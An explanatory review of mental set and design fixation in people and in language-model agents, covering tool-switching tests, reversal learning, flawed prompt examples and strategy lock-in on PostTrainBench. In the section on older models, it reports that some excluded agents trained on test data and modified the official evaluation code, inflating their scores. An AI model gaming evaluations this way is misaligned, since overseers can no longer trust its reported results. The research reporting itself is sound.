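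Only concentration resembles the perseverative errors of card sorting, and only if the agent had settled on B before B stopped working. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had settled on B in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 10. When they later missed the working group in these runs, DeepSeek went back to B 100% of the time and Gemini 93%. In most runs, MiMo-V2.5 never settled on B, so Ye attributes its failures to trouble forming a set. In a smaller trial of six runs, Claude Opus 4.8 behaved much like GPT-5.5 and completed 99% of requests after the change to C.

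Two of the models therefore show the human behaviour. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5 and GPT-5.5 behaved similarly in a small repeat with different software, so the pattern did not depend on one scaffold.

It is less clear which conditions affect mental set in language models. Ye did not vary the amount of practice before the change, though Crooks and McNeil found that more practice strengthens the set in people. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro adapted no better when failed tools returned a clearer message, saying they were temporarily unavailable, but Ye ran only a few such sessions.

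Instructions had a large effect on some models. Ye told agents to reuse the tool that had just worked and to switch groups as soon as it failed. GPT-5.5's set-shifting accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two models barely improved. Ye's instruction amounts to the solution and is much more specific than Luchins's warning, "Don't be blind." An earlier version of *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* also tested telling DeepSeek-V4-Pro to vary its tools. The agent used about twice as many different tools as under the other instruction, but it did not consistently choose the right ones more often.

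The control shows that the change of tools lowers performance, but not why an agent stays with the old group. The record of past calls could keep it there, but so could a preference from training for certain tool names. Ye reassigned the groups' roles to test for such a preference, but only with GPT-5.5, which rarely got stuck. Rerunning DeepSeek-V4-Pro from the same point with its earlier calls deleted would test the effect of the record more directly.

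### Reversal learning

Once one of Ye's tools stops working, it fails every time, so a few failures are strong evidence that it is broken. In reversal learning, the better option also changes without notice, but even the better option sometimes loses, so some persistence after a loss is correct.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, had models choose between two planets, E and V, 250 times. Each choice won or lost 100 coins. The chance of winning was 80% on E and 20% on V, or the reverse, or 50% on both. The odds changed once a model had mostly chosen the better planet, or after 16 choices at the latest. The three sets of odds came in either a fixed cycle or a random order.

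Suppose a player is 90% sure that E is the better planet, and E loses. Leaving aside ties and further changes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

The player should stay. After a second loss in a row, the probability falls to 0.36, so switching is better. A good player should therefore often ignore a single loss but seldom ignore several in a row.

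Wang and colleagues measured how often players switched after a loss, and how many times in a row they chose the previously better planet after a change. The table gives the results for the random order.

| | Switched after a loss | Choices of the old planet after a change | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 2.9 | 137 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 10.9 | 131 |
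| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 27.4 | 118 |

The comparison with people is approximate because the human figures come from a separate task. Gemini 3 Flash persisted far longer than people but won about as often, which is one reason not to treat every difference from people as an error.

The measure of persistence can also include correct choices. The odds never stay the same for more than 16 choices, so an average of 27 means that the count continued through later changes, after which the old planet could be the better one again. The random order can also go from "E is better" to a tie and back to "E is better", and a model that correctly stays with E then counts as persisting under Wang and colleagues' definition. This may help explain why all three models persisted longer in the random order than in the fixed one, yet also won more often.

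DeepSeek-V3.2's persistence is harder to explain away, since it switched after only 4% of losses. Wang and colleagues looked for the reason by fitting a simple learning model, in which each outcome r (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) moves the value V of the chosen planet part of the way towards it:

new V = V + η(r − V)

The learning rate η sets how far each outcome moves the estimate of a planet's value. For losses in the fixed order, η was estimated at 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.26 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.76 for people. If a planet's estimated value is 0.6, one loss lowers it to 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.18 for Gemini 3 Flash and −0.61 for people. On this account, DeepSeek-V3.2 persisted because losses hardly changed its estimates. Gemini 3 Flash learned about equally from wins and losses but almost always chose the planet it currently valued more, whereas people followed their estimates less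 strictly. Wang and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as direct measurements of a psychological process, but the results suggest that similar persistence can have different causes in different models.

### Models that know the experiment

Luchins's water jar problems and the card-sorting test have been in print for decades, so a current model has probably read descriptions of both. Such prior knowledge would make a human volunteer a poor subject, and it makes a model's results hard to interpret. A model that succeeds may only have recognised the trick, and one that fails may be reproducing a famous result.

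To test for a mental set acquired in training, the problem must be one whose ordinary form the model has already learned, just as the chess players had to know the smothered mate. The altered version must be new to the model, or the test is invalid. When the set is supposed to form within a session, the model should be unfamiliar with the test's design, because a model that expects the rule to change can look for the change.

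Ye dealt with this by replacing cards with ordinary office tools and searching the models' written reasoning for signs that they recognised a test. Explicit references to a test, benchmark or experiment appeared in none of 35,095 passages from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and in 37 of 44,240 from MiMo-V2.5. This is reassuring, though a model can recognise a test without writing it down. Wang and colleagues instead told the models that the better planet might change several times. DeepSeek-V3.2 persisted anyway, so telling a model about a change does not guarantee that it will adapt.

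Tests on models trained on the mental set literature are still relevant to predicting what research agents will do, since those agents were trained on the same literature. The results are harder to use as evidence that mental set has the same cause in models and people.

### Searching for an alternative while staying with the old idea

The chess players who missed the shorter mate said they were looking for another solution, but their eyes stayed on the squares involved in the first one. None of the model studies reproduces this finding, but one of Ye's logs shows similar behavior. MiMo-V2.5 had been using tools from groups A and B when C became the only group that worked. When its first scheduling call failed, it wrote, "Let me try other tools", and after the next calls failed it wrote that it would try again. It made eight scheduling calls in that turn, five to A, three to B and none to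 C.

The resemblance is limited. The chess players knew exactly what they were looking for, whereas MiMo-V2.5 took the failures to mean that no morning slot was free, so it had no particular reason to expect a different answer from another group of tools. The log is also a single example, and tool calls show what an agent did, not necessarily what it attended to. In the log of a similar turn, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not search at all. The model tried two tools from the old group, noted that all had failed, and drafted an email proposing an afternoon meeting although the user had asked for the morning.

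In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors in *MedEinst*, the model's written reasoning left out the changed findings. In others, it mentioned them but analysed them too little or explained them away. This fits Bilalić and colleagues' proposal that a familiar pattern draws attention to the evidence that suits it, but written reasoning may not accurately reflect the evidence a model used.

Ye's saved sessions would allow a control like the altered chess position, in which the familiar mate was impossible. An experimenter could resume a stuck agent with A and B removed from its list of tools and see whether it then uses C. If it does, the agent could use C all along, and having A and B available was keeping it from doing so.

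## Design fixation and functional fixedness

Karl Duncker gave people candles, tacks, matches and small cardboard boxes and asked them to fix the candles to a door. The solution is to tack a box to the door and stand a candle on it. One group received the candles, tacks and matches inside the boxes, and the other received the same materials with the boxes empty. In a monograph published in English in 1945, Duncker reported that all seven people given empty boxes solved the problem, but only three of the seven given full ones did. These groups were small, but Robert Adamson found a similar gap when he repeated the experiment with 57 students in 1952. In his version, 86% solved the problem with empty boxes and 41% with full ones.

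Duncker called the obstacle functional fixedness. Both groups were already familiar with boxes, so familiarity alone can't explain the difference. Seeing a box hold tacks made it harder to think of the box as a shelf. Emptying the box removed this reminder of its usual use without hinting at the solution.

### Copying a flawed example

In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith (the psychologist who had studied misleading clues and breaks) looked for a similar obstacle in engineering design. Student designers, working alone, produced ideas for a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. A control group received only the written brief, while the other group also received a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017, *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*).

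The flaws in the examples made copying easy to recognise. A designer who borrows a good feature from an example may simply be using good information, but a feature that the brief forbids should not appear at all. The coffee-cup brief, reproduced in cmudrc's *Disposable spill-proof coffee cup*, forbids straws and mouthpieces, but the example cup had both.

Designers who saw an example repeated its features, including the flawed ones, more often than the control group did, even when the instructions told them to avoid particular features. Their designs were also less varied. *Idea fixation in design* notes that most participants were senior mechanical engineering students, but Jansson and Smith ran one experiment with professional engineers, who also became fixated.

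According to *Design fixation*, a later paper that models the effect, the researchers presented the drawing as a guide to the format of the answer. Participants may therefore have followed it because they took it as a sign of what the researchers wanted. This explanation is harder to defend for participants who were explicitly told to leave a feature out.

Later experiments have had mixed results on whether such instructions work. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2003), in *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving*, gave the bicycle-rack and coffee-cup problems to 89 undergraduates who were not designers. Those who saw a flawed example became fixated, but a warning not to reproduce its flaws eliminated the effect. Their larger follow-up study, *Following the wrong footsteps*, also found that instructions reduced fixation. However, Neroni and Crilly (2020), in *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating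 individual vulnerability to fixation*, list several studies besides Jansson and Smith's in which warnings failed. In one, researchers told participants that examples restrict creativity and asked them not to let that happen, but this did not help.

Neroni and Crilly suspected that people believe warnings about fixation apply to others but not to themselves. They had some participants solve Luchins's jar problems, then showed them the shortcut they had missed. Others only read about the effect, and a control group did related arithmetic. The 109 participants included in the analysis then looked for paths through grids of letters. They practiced on grids that required a long route before a shorter one became available.

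| Preparation | Kept using the long route | Failed when only the short route worked |
|---|---|---|
| Saw their own error on the jars | 72% | 67% |
| Read about the effect | 94% | 74% |
| Arithmetic only | 92% | 82% |

Seeing their own error helped people on the problem with two routes. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. The test was also a puzzle with a single best answer, so it is unclear whether the same lesson would make designers less likely to copy a drawing.

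### Engineering faculty

*A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception* (Linsey, Tseng and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people who teach design resist a bad example. Most participants were engineering professors at a workshop on innovation. They had 45 minutes to design a device that shells peanuts quickly without electricity, for places such as Haiti and West Africa, and there was a prize for the most solutions.

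The analysis covered 31 people in three groups. Nine received only the brief. Twelve also saw a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells. The press was complex, costly to make and likely to damage the nuts, and it left them mixed with the broken shells. The last ten saw the press and received help: a short description of the functions the device must perform, some analogies, a list of energy sources and a rough calculation.

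Participants who saw only the press produced fewer ideas than the control group, used more of the press's eight features, and chose petrol engines for a larger share of their designs. Across the whole study, individual participants used the press's features between 1 and 43 times.

Some of those features were sensible, and people in the control group thought of them too. Linsey and colleagues had deliberately built the example from common solutions. A participant who never saw the press could therefore produce a design that resembles it, so the evidence of fixation is the difference between the groups.

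The help probably reduced fixation, but the evidence is weaker than Linsey and colleagues suggest. The group with help did not differ significantly in number of ideas from the group that saw only the press. The p-values were 0.08 for the share of the press's features used and 0.09 for the number of energy sources, so gaps of that size would arise fairly often by chance in groups this small. Participants received all parts of the help together, so the experiment can't show which part mattered.

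The professors knew that seeing the press had influenced them, but not in which direction. Those who saw it without help tended to think the influence was positive, although they produced fewer ideas than the control group. Those who received help were unsure. Bilalić's chess players also wrongly believed they were searching the whole board. Asking people is therefore a poor way to find out whether they are fixated.

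### Whose knowledge the example fits

Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993) report in *Fixation Effects* that other researchers' attempts to reproduce Jansson and Smith's result had largely failed, and that familiarity with existing products seemed to explain some of the apparent fixation. A person who draws a common type of bicycle rack may have copied it from the example or remembered it from seeing one on a car.

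Purcell and colleagues therefore chose a problem from the original set for which they could control familiarity. They compared designers from different disciplines, using the original picture and a new one. Fixation appeared only among designers from the original study's discipline who saw the original picture.

In *Design and other types of fixation*, Purcell and Gero (1996) review a series of experiments in which mechanical engineers became fixated on example designs and industrial designers did not. They suggest that designers fixate more on an example when it uses principles covered by their training. On this account, a mechanical engineer sees a familiar mechanism and starts refining it, while industrial designers have learned to look for different solutions or find the mechanism less compelling.

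Under this explanation, Chrysikou and Weisberg's students should have shown little fixation, because they had no engineering training to match the example, but they copied its flaws. Expertise might affect how strongly people fixate on an example without being necessary for fixation. The experiments also differ in how they measure copying. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 studies with a similar design, found that methods and results varied widely, so a single failed replication is weak evidence about which factor was responsible.

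### When examples help

Looking at existing products can help designers, and an experiment that shows only bad examples cannot measure that benefit. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined the results of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples and covered fewer categories of idea, but their ideas were more novel.

A designer's ideas can be narrower in range and also more novel. Range is measured by the number of categories one person's ideas cover, while novelty is usually measured by how rare an idea is among those that everyone in the study produced. Suppose one designer sketches a roof rack, a boot rack and a tow-bar rack, all of them ordinary. Another sees an unusual rack that folds into the bumper and sketches three versions of it. The second designer has covered one category instead of three, but with rarer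 ideas.

The effect of an example depends on what kind it is and when it appears. Linsey and colleagues cite evidence that common solutions cause more fixation than unusual ones. They also describe an experiment in which information that plainly resembled the problem influenced people even if they saw it before starting, while information with a less obvious connection helped only people who had already begun work. A designer who wants variety might therefore start without examples and look at distant ones later. In *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design* (2011), Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues propose a similar division between examples that restrict ideas and examples that stimulate them, which is useful only if someone can tell in advance which kind an example is.

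Researchers also disagree about why examples narrow the search. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* contrasts two explanations, unconscious conformity and sampling. On the sampling account, an example makes one type of idea come to mind more often, so a person with limited time reaches fewer ideas of other types, even though nothing blocks them.

A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are five types of bicycle rack and a designer draws ten ideas at random. If each type has a 20% chance each time, the expected number of types is

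5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 4.5

If an example raises its own type to 60% and leaves 10% for each of the others, the expected number is

(1 − 0.4¹⁰) + 4 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 3.6

With ten ideas, the designer loses almost one type of rack, even though every type remains possible. With thirty, the figures are 5.0 and 4.8, so most of the loss disappears, and the remedy is to produce more ideas. If people were instead unable to think of the other types, asking for more ideas would help much less, and the remedy would be to take the example away or reframe the problem.

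### How design fixation differs from mental set

The clearest difference between mental set and design fixation is that Luchins's participants had to carry out a method themselves, while Jansson and Smith's participants needed only to see a picture. The amount of practice is a less clear difference, because a single practice problem was enough to produce a mental set in Crooks and McNeil's experiment, and one worked problem is not very different from one example.

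Mental set and design fixation also do different kinds of harm. A jar problem has one best solution, so an experimenter can count the people who missed it. Design problems have many acceptable solutions, so a fixated designer may produce a good bicycle rack while leaving most of the alternatives unexplored. This loss is visible only when someone compares many designs. It matters most when a team wants several independent attempts, because ten people who have all seen the same example may produce only a few distinct ideas.

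Crilly and Cardoso consider a designer fixated when an unconscious bias from earlier experience, knowledge or assumptions restricts the exploration of possible designs, whether or not the result is bad. By this definition, a designer who deliberately keeps a proven feature to save time is not fixated, although the finished product may look the same. They also note that most experiments cover only the early stage in which people sketch ideas. There is much less evidence that an example keeps influencing people over weeks of building and testing.

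### Examples in a language model's prompt

People often put examples in a language model's prompt so that it will imitate the form of the answer, which means that resemblance alone is not a sign of fixation. Jansson and Smith's method deals with this by including a flaw in the example that the instructions rule out.

Mark Chen, Jerry Tworek and colleagues used a similar design in an early study of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They gave the model programming problems preceded by worked examples, some of which contained subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. Instructing it to write correct code did not remove the gap, which was wider for larger models.

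This resembles the engineers who copied a flaw they had been told to avoid, but the cause may be quite different. Codex learned to continue text, and buggy code in ordinary files tends to appear alongside more buggy code, so continuing in the same style is a reasonable prediction even if it is a bad answer. Developers have since trained models much more heavily to follow instructions, so the 2021 result is weak evidence of how often current models copy a flaw.

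Good examples can improve a model's ideas slightly. In *Ideas Are Dimes a Dozen* (2023), Karan Girotra, Lennart Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4 for new products that would sell to college students for less than $50. Survey respondents rated their probability of buying at an average of 47% for ideas GPT-4 produced without examples, 49% for ideas it produced after seeing successful ones, and 40% for ideas from university students. These ratings don't measure whether the examples reduced variety, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

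Language models also produce similar ideas when they have no example to copy. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang, Yuanjun Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 responses compared time to either a river or a weaver. This repetition must come from training, which makes it closer to a long-term mental set than to design fixation.

Research ideas show a similar problem. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) had a model generate 4,000 ideas on each of several topics. After they removed near-duplicates, about 200 remained, or 5%. The prompts included summaries of published papers as examples, so the count can't be used to separate what the model copied from what it would have proposed anyway. Still, the result shows that asking for more ideas is a limited remedy. In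 the bicycle rack calculation, thirty ideas recovered nearly all the variety because every type had a reasonable chance of appearing. When a model gives most types a very small chance, thousands of ideas may not be enough.

Prompts can recover some variety. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, found that GPT-4's product ideas were more alike than those from groups of people, but that asking the model to work through the task in steps brought the variety of its ideas close to the human level. An unusual example might also help by moving a model off its default answer, if each run receives a different example. Giving every run the same one would probably replace one common answer with another.

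A direct test of design fixation in a research agent needs a group of runs without an example, for the same reason that Linsey and colleagues needed a control group. Suppose an experimenter asks for a plan to train a small model and supplies a past plan that tunes its settings on the test data, a serious error because it inflates the final score. The figures below are invented.

| Prompt | Plans that tune on the test data |
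|---|---|
| Brief only | 10% |
| Brief and flawed plan | 40% |
| Brief, flawed plan and an instruction not to tune on test data | 35% |

The example accounts for 30 percentage points, and the remaining 10 are errors the model makes without it. The instruction removes only 5 points, so in this invented case the agent would resemble Jansson and Smith's engineers more than Chrysikou and Weisberg's students. A second measure should count the different kinds of plan in each set of runs, because an example could narrow the range even if no plan contained the flaw.

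Linsey and colleagues note that designers can fixate on their own ideas as well as on examples they are given. An AI agent's first working script stays in its context or its files while it plans the next experiment. If the agent treats that script as the pattern for later ones, it may keep varying the details without considering a different kind of approach.

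## Research agents that keep their first strategy

Lim and colleagues counted how often research agents switched to a different kind of approach in 1,338 runs of PostTrainBench. This benchmark gives an agent ten hours and one graphics processor (GPU) to post-train a small language model, which means training a base model that only continues text so that it can perform tasks. Each agent had to raise the model's score on one of seven tests, in subjects such as mathematics, programming, science and health. The agents ran in three scaffolds: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and OpenCode, which works with models from many companies.

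Lim and colleagues concluded that agents are good at carrying out a strategy but seldom reconsider it, a pattern they call strategy lock-in. A locked-in agent keeps its first strategy for the whole run and adjusts only the details.

### Strategy and execution

Lim and colleagues define a strategy as the combination of training algorithm, source of training data and sequence of training stages. They count everything else as execution, including data formats, learning rates and bug fixes.

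They distinguish five algorithms. Full fine-tuning trains all of a model's parameters on worked examples. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning uses the same kind of examples but trains only a small set of added parameters, so it needs less memory. The others are reinforcement learning, preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and distillation, which uses the outputs of a stronger model.

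The line between strategy and execution is debatable. Switching from full to parameter-efficient fine-tuning counts as a change of strategy, although the model learns from the same examples. Redesigning the reward in reinforcement learning can change what the model learns, but it counts as execution.

The split leads to a formula for how far a run falls short. Let V\* be the best score that any strategy could reach, V\*(s₁) the best score that the agent's first strategy could reach, and V(τ) the best score in the run. If the agent never leaves its first strategy, then

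V\* − V(τ) = [V\* − V\*(s₁)] + [V\*(s₁) − V(τ)]

The first bracket is the strategy gap and the second is the execution gap. Suppose the best possible score is 80, the first strategy could reach 65, and the agent reaches 60. The strategy gap is then 15 points and the execution gap is 5, so perfect tuning of the first strategy would gain only 5 points. In a real run, nobody knows V\* or V\*(s₁), so the formula clarifies the argument but can't be used to measure either gap.

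Lim and colleagues counted a training experiment only if a command started to update a model's parameters. They found 5,111 experiments in 900 runs. The other 438 runs never trained a model by this count, which casts some doubt on the conclusion that agents execute reliably. The researchers used scripts and a language model to label each experiment's strategy, then reviewed the labels. They could identify the algorithm in 4,378 experiments. Pairing each of these with the next one in the same run gave 3,557 pairs to compare.

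### How often the strategy changed

The strategy changed in 74 of the 3,557 pairs, or 2.1%. The algorithm changed in 35 pairs, the data source in 38 and the training stages in one.

| Scaffold | Most common first algorithm | Pairs in which the strategy changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Full fine-tuning (72% of runs with a known first strategy) | 54 of 1,203 (4.5%) |
| Codex CLI | Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (90%) | 15 of 943 (1.6%) |
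| OpenCode | Full fine-tuning (66%) | 5 of 1,411 (0.4%) |

The first strategy depended much more on the agent than on the task. PostTrainBench pairs seven tests with four base models, and in all 28 combinations Claude Code was more likely than Codex to start with full fine-tuning, while Codex was more likely to start with parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

These defaults could come from the model or the scaffold, and the same company often makes both. In a few extra runs, GLM-5.2, a model from a different company, worked inside Claude Code and used full fine-tuning in all 24 of its successful training runs. That fits a default set by the scaffold, but GLM-5.2 may have the same default itself. Scaffolds can impose defaults. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents, including some that ran in Codex, a set of training tools that required full fine-tuning for any training on worked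 examples.

The 2.1% figure probably understates how often agents changed strategy, because Lim and colleagues could identify the data source for only 1,801 experiments. Those experiments span 1,401 pairs, and the data source changed in 2.7% of them rather than 1.1%. Still, at most 55 of the 900 runs that trained a model (6%) had a recorded change of strategy. All 35 changes of algorithm occurred in 16 runs, and the upper limit of 55 assumes that every other change came from a different run.

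Rarely changing strategy is not in itself an error, because switching did not always help. In one of the 16 runs, a move to preference training raised the model's win rate on a writing test from about 8% to 16.7%. In another, the same move lowered the score on a substitute for that test from 0.54 to 0.48. Yu and colleagues found that only 1 of 35 uses of preference training came with an improvement, so agents that avoided it may have been right.

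Better evidence of perseveration comes from AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems on which the default strategies nearly always failed. Agents in Codex solved about 1% of the problems on average and changed strategy in 2.5% of pairs. Those in OpenCode solved about 2% and changed strategy in 0.5%. These agents had little to lose by trying something else. Claude Code agents changed strategy more often (10.6%), but they did so just as often on the writing test. Since no human researchers did the same task, we can't tell whether people would have changed strategy more often.

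### Added experience and added compute

Lim and colleagues then tested whether agents keep their first strategy because they lack something. They used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to post-train one small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, for AIME 2025, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and HumanEval (short programs). They ran each setting three times, for ten hours per run on four GPUs.

One possibility was that the agent lacked experience. The researchers gave it a journal for plans and results, a library of advice drawn from training software documentation, and a second agent that evaluated the trained model on request and suggested what to do next. Average scores rose from 65% to 77% on GSM8K and from 32% to 63% on HumanEval.

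But the agent's strategy did not change. Lim and colleagues took one run per test and sorted the evaluator's suggestions by type. The agent adopted all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy.

| Test | Execution suggestions adopted | Strategy suggestions adopted |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6 of 6 | 0 of 7 |
| HumanEval | 11 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| AIME 2025 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 |

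The 43 suggestions come from three runs, and Lim and colleagues counted a suggestion again each time the evaluator repeated it, so the suggestions are not independent cases. In the HumanEval run, which produced 14 variants of supervised training, all 11 strategy suggestions were the same advice to try reinforcement learning.

On AIME 2025 the agent started with reinforcement learning and turned down three suggestions to add supervised training before it. It therefore kept whichever strategy it had started with, rather than simply preferring supervised training.

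The evaluator was also Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, so the same model recommended a new strategy when reviewing the work but declined to adopt one when doing it. The two agents had different instructions and different context, and the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. It does rule out the explanation that the model couldn't think of an alternative.

Another possibility was that the agent lacked compute for reasoning. The agent with added experience used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the plain one. On GSM8K, about 90% of its improvement came in the first half of its token use, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On AIME 2025, about 14 million extra tokens yielded one more solved problem, which could be due to chance. Lim and colleagues conclude that extra compute refines a strategy without leading the agent to revise it. The evidence is indirect because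 they tracked token use during runs instead of assigning agents different amounts. They also did not test whether more reasoning at the moment of decision would help.

### A human decision before or during the run

Finally, Lim and colleagues tested whether the agent persists because it fails to decide to switch strategies. They had a person make that decision, either before training or partway through.

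Before training on AIME 2025 began, a reviewer rejected the agent's plan for supervised training and asked it to use most of its budget for reinforcement learning. The agent complied. Because the base model could already answer in the right format, it also dropped the short supervised stage that the reviewer had allowed. But it stayed with reinforcement learning as firmly as other agents stayed with their defaults. Its best score came early and most later training runs scored zero, yet the agent kept adjusting settings without going back to its best model.

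For the mid-run test, the researchers took one completed run per test and restarted it from an intermediate point in two versions, each with the same time remaining as the original. In one, they told the agent to switch to a named alternative based on reinforcement learning. In the other, they asked it to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative.

| After the branch point | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
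|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Asked to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told to switch | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

The instruction to switch gained 17.44 points on GSM8K and 10.8 on HumanEval. The gain on AIME 2025 is too small to mean much. Agents that were only asked to reconsider kept supervised training every time. (The scores in that row are not strictly comparable, since the GSM8K figure comes from 150 problems and the AIME figure allowed one attempt per problem instead of eight.)

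The gains are less impressive when compared with the scores of other runs. The original GSM8K run scored 47.8%, while three other runs that also had the journal, library and evaluator averaged 77.3%. The instruction to switch improved an unusually poor run but still left it 12 points below the average for uninterrupted runs. On HumanEval, the agent told to switch only matched the average for uninterrupted runs. Lim and colleagues say they picked the runs at random, but one run per test can easily be unrepresentative.

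The 17.44 points may also not all be due to the strategy gap. In a GSM8K run from the larger set, Claude Code raised a model from 10% to 65% within four hours by supervised training alone, so part of the gain may make up for poor execution of the first strategy. The researchers also chose the branch points and alternatives after seeing how the original runs ended, which the agent could not do. The comparison shows that a better result was possible, but not that the agent had enough evidence to know it.

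On HumanEval, the evaluator named reinforcement learning 11 times without effect, but a single instruction from the researchers worked. The agent may fail to decide to switch, as Lim and colleagues argue, or it may treat another agent's suggestions as optional and a user's instructions as binding. Giving the evaluator's advice as a user instruction would help separate these explanations.

### Older models and small samples

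The three diagnostic experiments used Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.2 for comparison. More capable models have appeared since. Lim and colleagues tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 in preliminary runs but left them out because they either varied too much between runs or contaminated their training, for instance by training on the test data.

In six preliminary runs with Fable 5, the best HumanEval run reached 54%, against an average of 32% for Opus 4.6 without help. One AIME run spent about 72% of its time diagnosing slow training and had 83 minutes left for training and evaluation. Some runs modified the official evaluation code, which inflated their reported scores.

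These exclusions make the comparisons cleaner, but they leave open whether newer models also keep their first strategy. The experiments also used only three runs per setting, one base model and three tests, so they give only a rough idea of how widely the results apply.

### Whether internal states reveal a bad commitment

Lim and colleagues inferred commitment from what agents did. An earlier signal inside the model might let someone step in before an agent wastes hours. Mehta and Datta tested such a signal in *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), using agents that answer questions by searching for documents.

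A language model converts the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, at each layer of its network. Mehta and Datta gave Llama-3.1-70B 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set that often requires combining facts from several documents, and ran each question ten times. After the fourth step of each run, they recorded the hidden state and compared it across runs of the same question. For n runs with hidden states h₁ to hₙ, their measure is the average over all pairs:

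similarity = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ), summed over i < j

Ten runs give 45 pairs. The cosine for a pair is 1 when its two lists point in the same direction, so a high average means the runs have reached similar internal states. Mehta and Datta call this representational commitment.

When the ten runs on a question had more similar hidden states, the number of steps they took varied less (r = −0.35). A similar link appeared in two other models and on a second set of questions. However, runs that find the same documents will have similar hidden states and similar lengths. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation better (r = −0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the link with hidden states disappeared. Hidden states also had almost no link with the variation on hard questions (r = −0.02), where a warning would be most useful.

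The measure can show that repeated runs have settled, but not whether they settled on the right answer. Average similarity was 0.90 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, and the two groups overlapped.

Mehta and Datta also tried telling the agent, after three steps, to commit to a line of reasoning. This reduced the variation between runs by 28% compared with irrelevant text of the same length. Compared with no added text, the reduction was only 15% and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy did not improve.

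The study also does not directly measure strategy lock-in, because it compares separate runs and never observes one agent failing to change strategy. Even if all the Claude Code runs in Lim and colleagues' analysis started with full fine-tuning, that agreement would not show whether any of them could later switch.

### What makes agents switch more, or less

*TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system, also tested on PostTrainBench, that changed strategy far more often. Before training, a planning agent consults a library of more than 300 papers and lists possible ways to prepare data and train the model. One agent then proposes a change, another implements it, and a third compares the results with those of an earlier version. Each round changes only one component so that the comparison shows the effect of that change.

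The strategy changed in 37.5% of pairs of consecutive training runs, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. A change means a new training objective or data source. The two studies measure slightly different things on different runs, which may explain why Claude Code's rate is about twice the 4.5% that Lim and colleagues found.

Part of the increase follows from the design, because a system that must add, refine or replace one component in each round will often replace the data or the training method. Still, the result shows that lock-in depends on the scaffold, since the system's agents ran on GLM-5.2, the same model that never changed its training algorithm in Lim and colleagues' extra runs.

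The system also scored higher, with a weighted average of 39.0 against 31.7 for Claude Code with the same model. On one base model, removing the planning stage lowered the score from 37.8 to 32.5, and removing the one-change-at-a-time rule lowered it to 34.2. *TrainExplorer* gives no switch rates for these reduced versions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from switching. The papers may also have supplied better recipes.

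*RSI-Master* (2026) gives another sign that advice from a second agent can work. Reports from its reviewing agent changed the main agent's direction throughout the run, whereas the main agent in Lim and colleagues' experiment ignored every such suggestion. RSI-Master gained 6.4 points on average between hours 6 and 12, compared with 1.8 for Claude Code and 4.4 for Codex. The paper acknowledges that smaller late gains do not prove that the other agents were stuck on their first strategies. Those agents also left no comparable logs.

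In open-ended research, switching too readily can be the bigger problem. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* tests this in Station, a simulated research community of six agents that run experiments, publish papers and write to each other. The agents investigate questions from published papers without seeing the findings, and have no score to guide them. They take turns over a run of 300 rounds.

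Station enforces persistence by requiring every agent except one supervisor agent to commit to a research direction for at least 60 rounds. The supervisor has instructions to reject almost all requests to leave early and to make agents fix bugs or try other implementations instead. Every 50 rounds, each agent must also review its own work from the viewpoint of an outside expert.

On a task about planning in a game-playing program, agents rediscovered 75.8% of the original paper's findings with both devices and 57.9% without them. Removing the devices also shortened the average project from 67.0 to 55.5 rounds. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* reports three runs for each version. It removed both devices together, so the gain may come from the reviews as much as from the enforced commitment.

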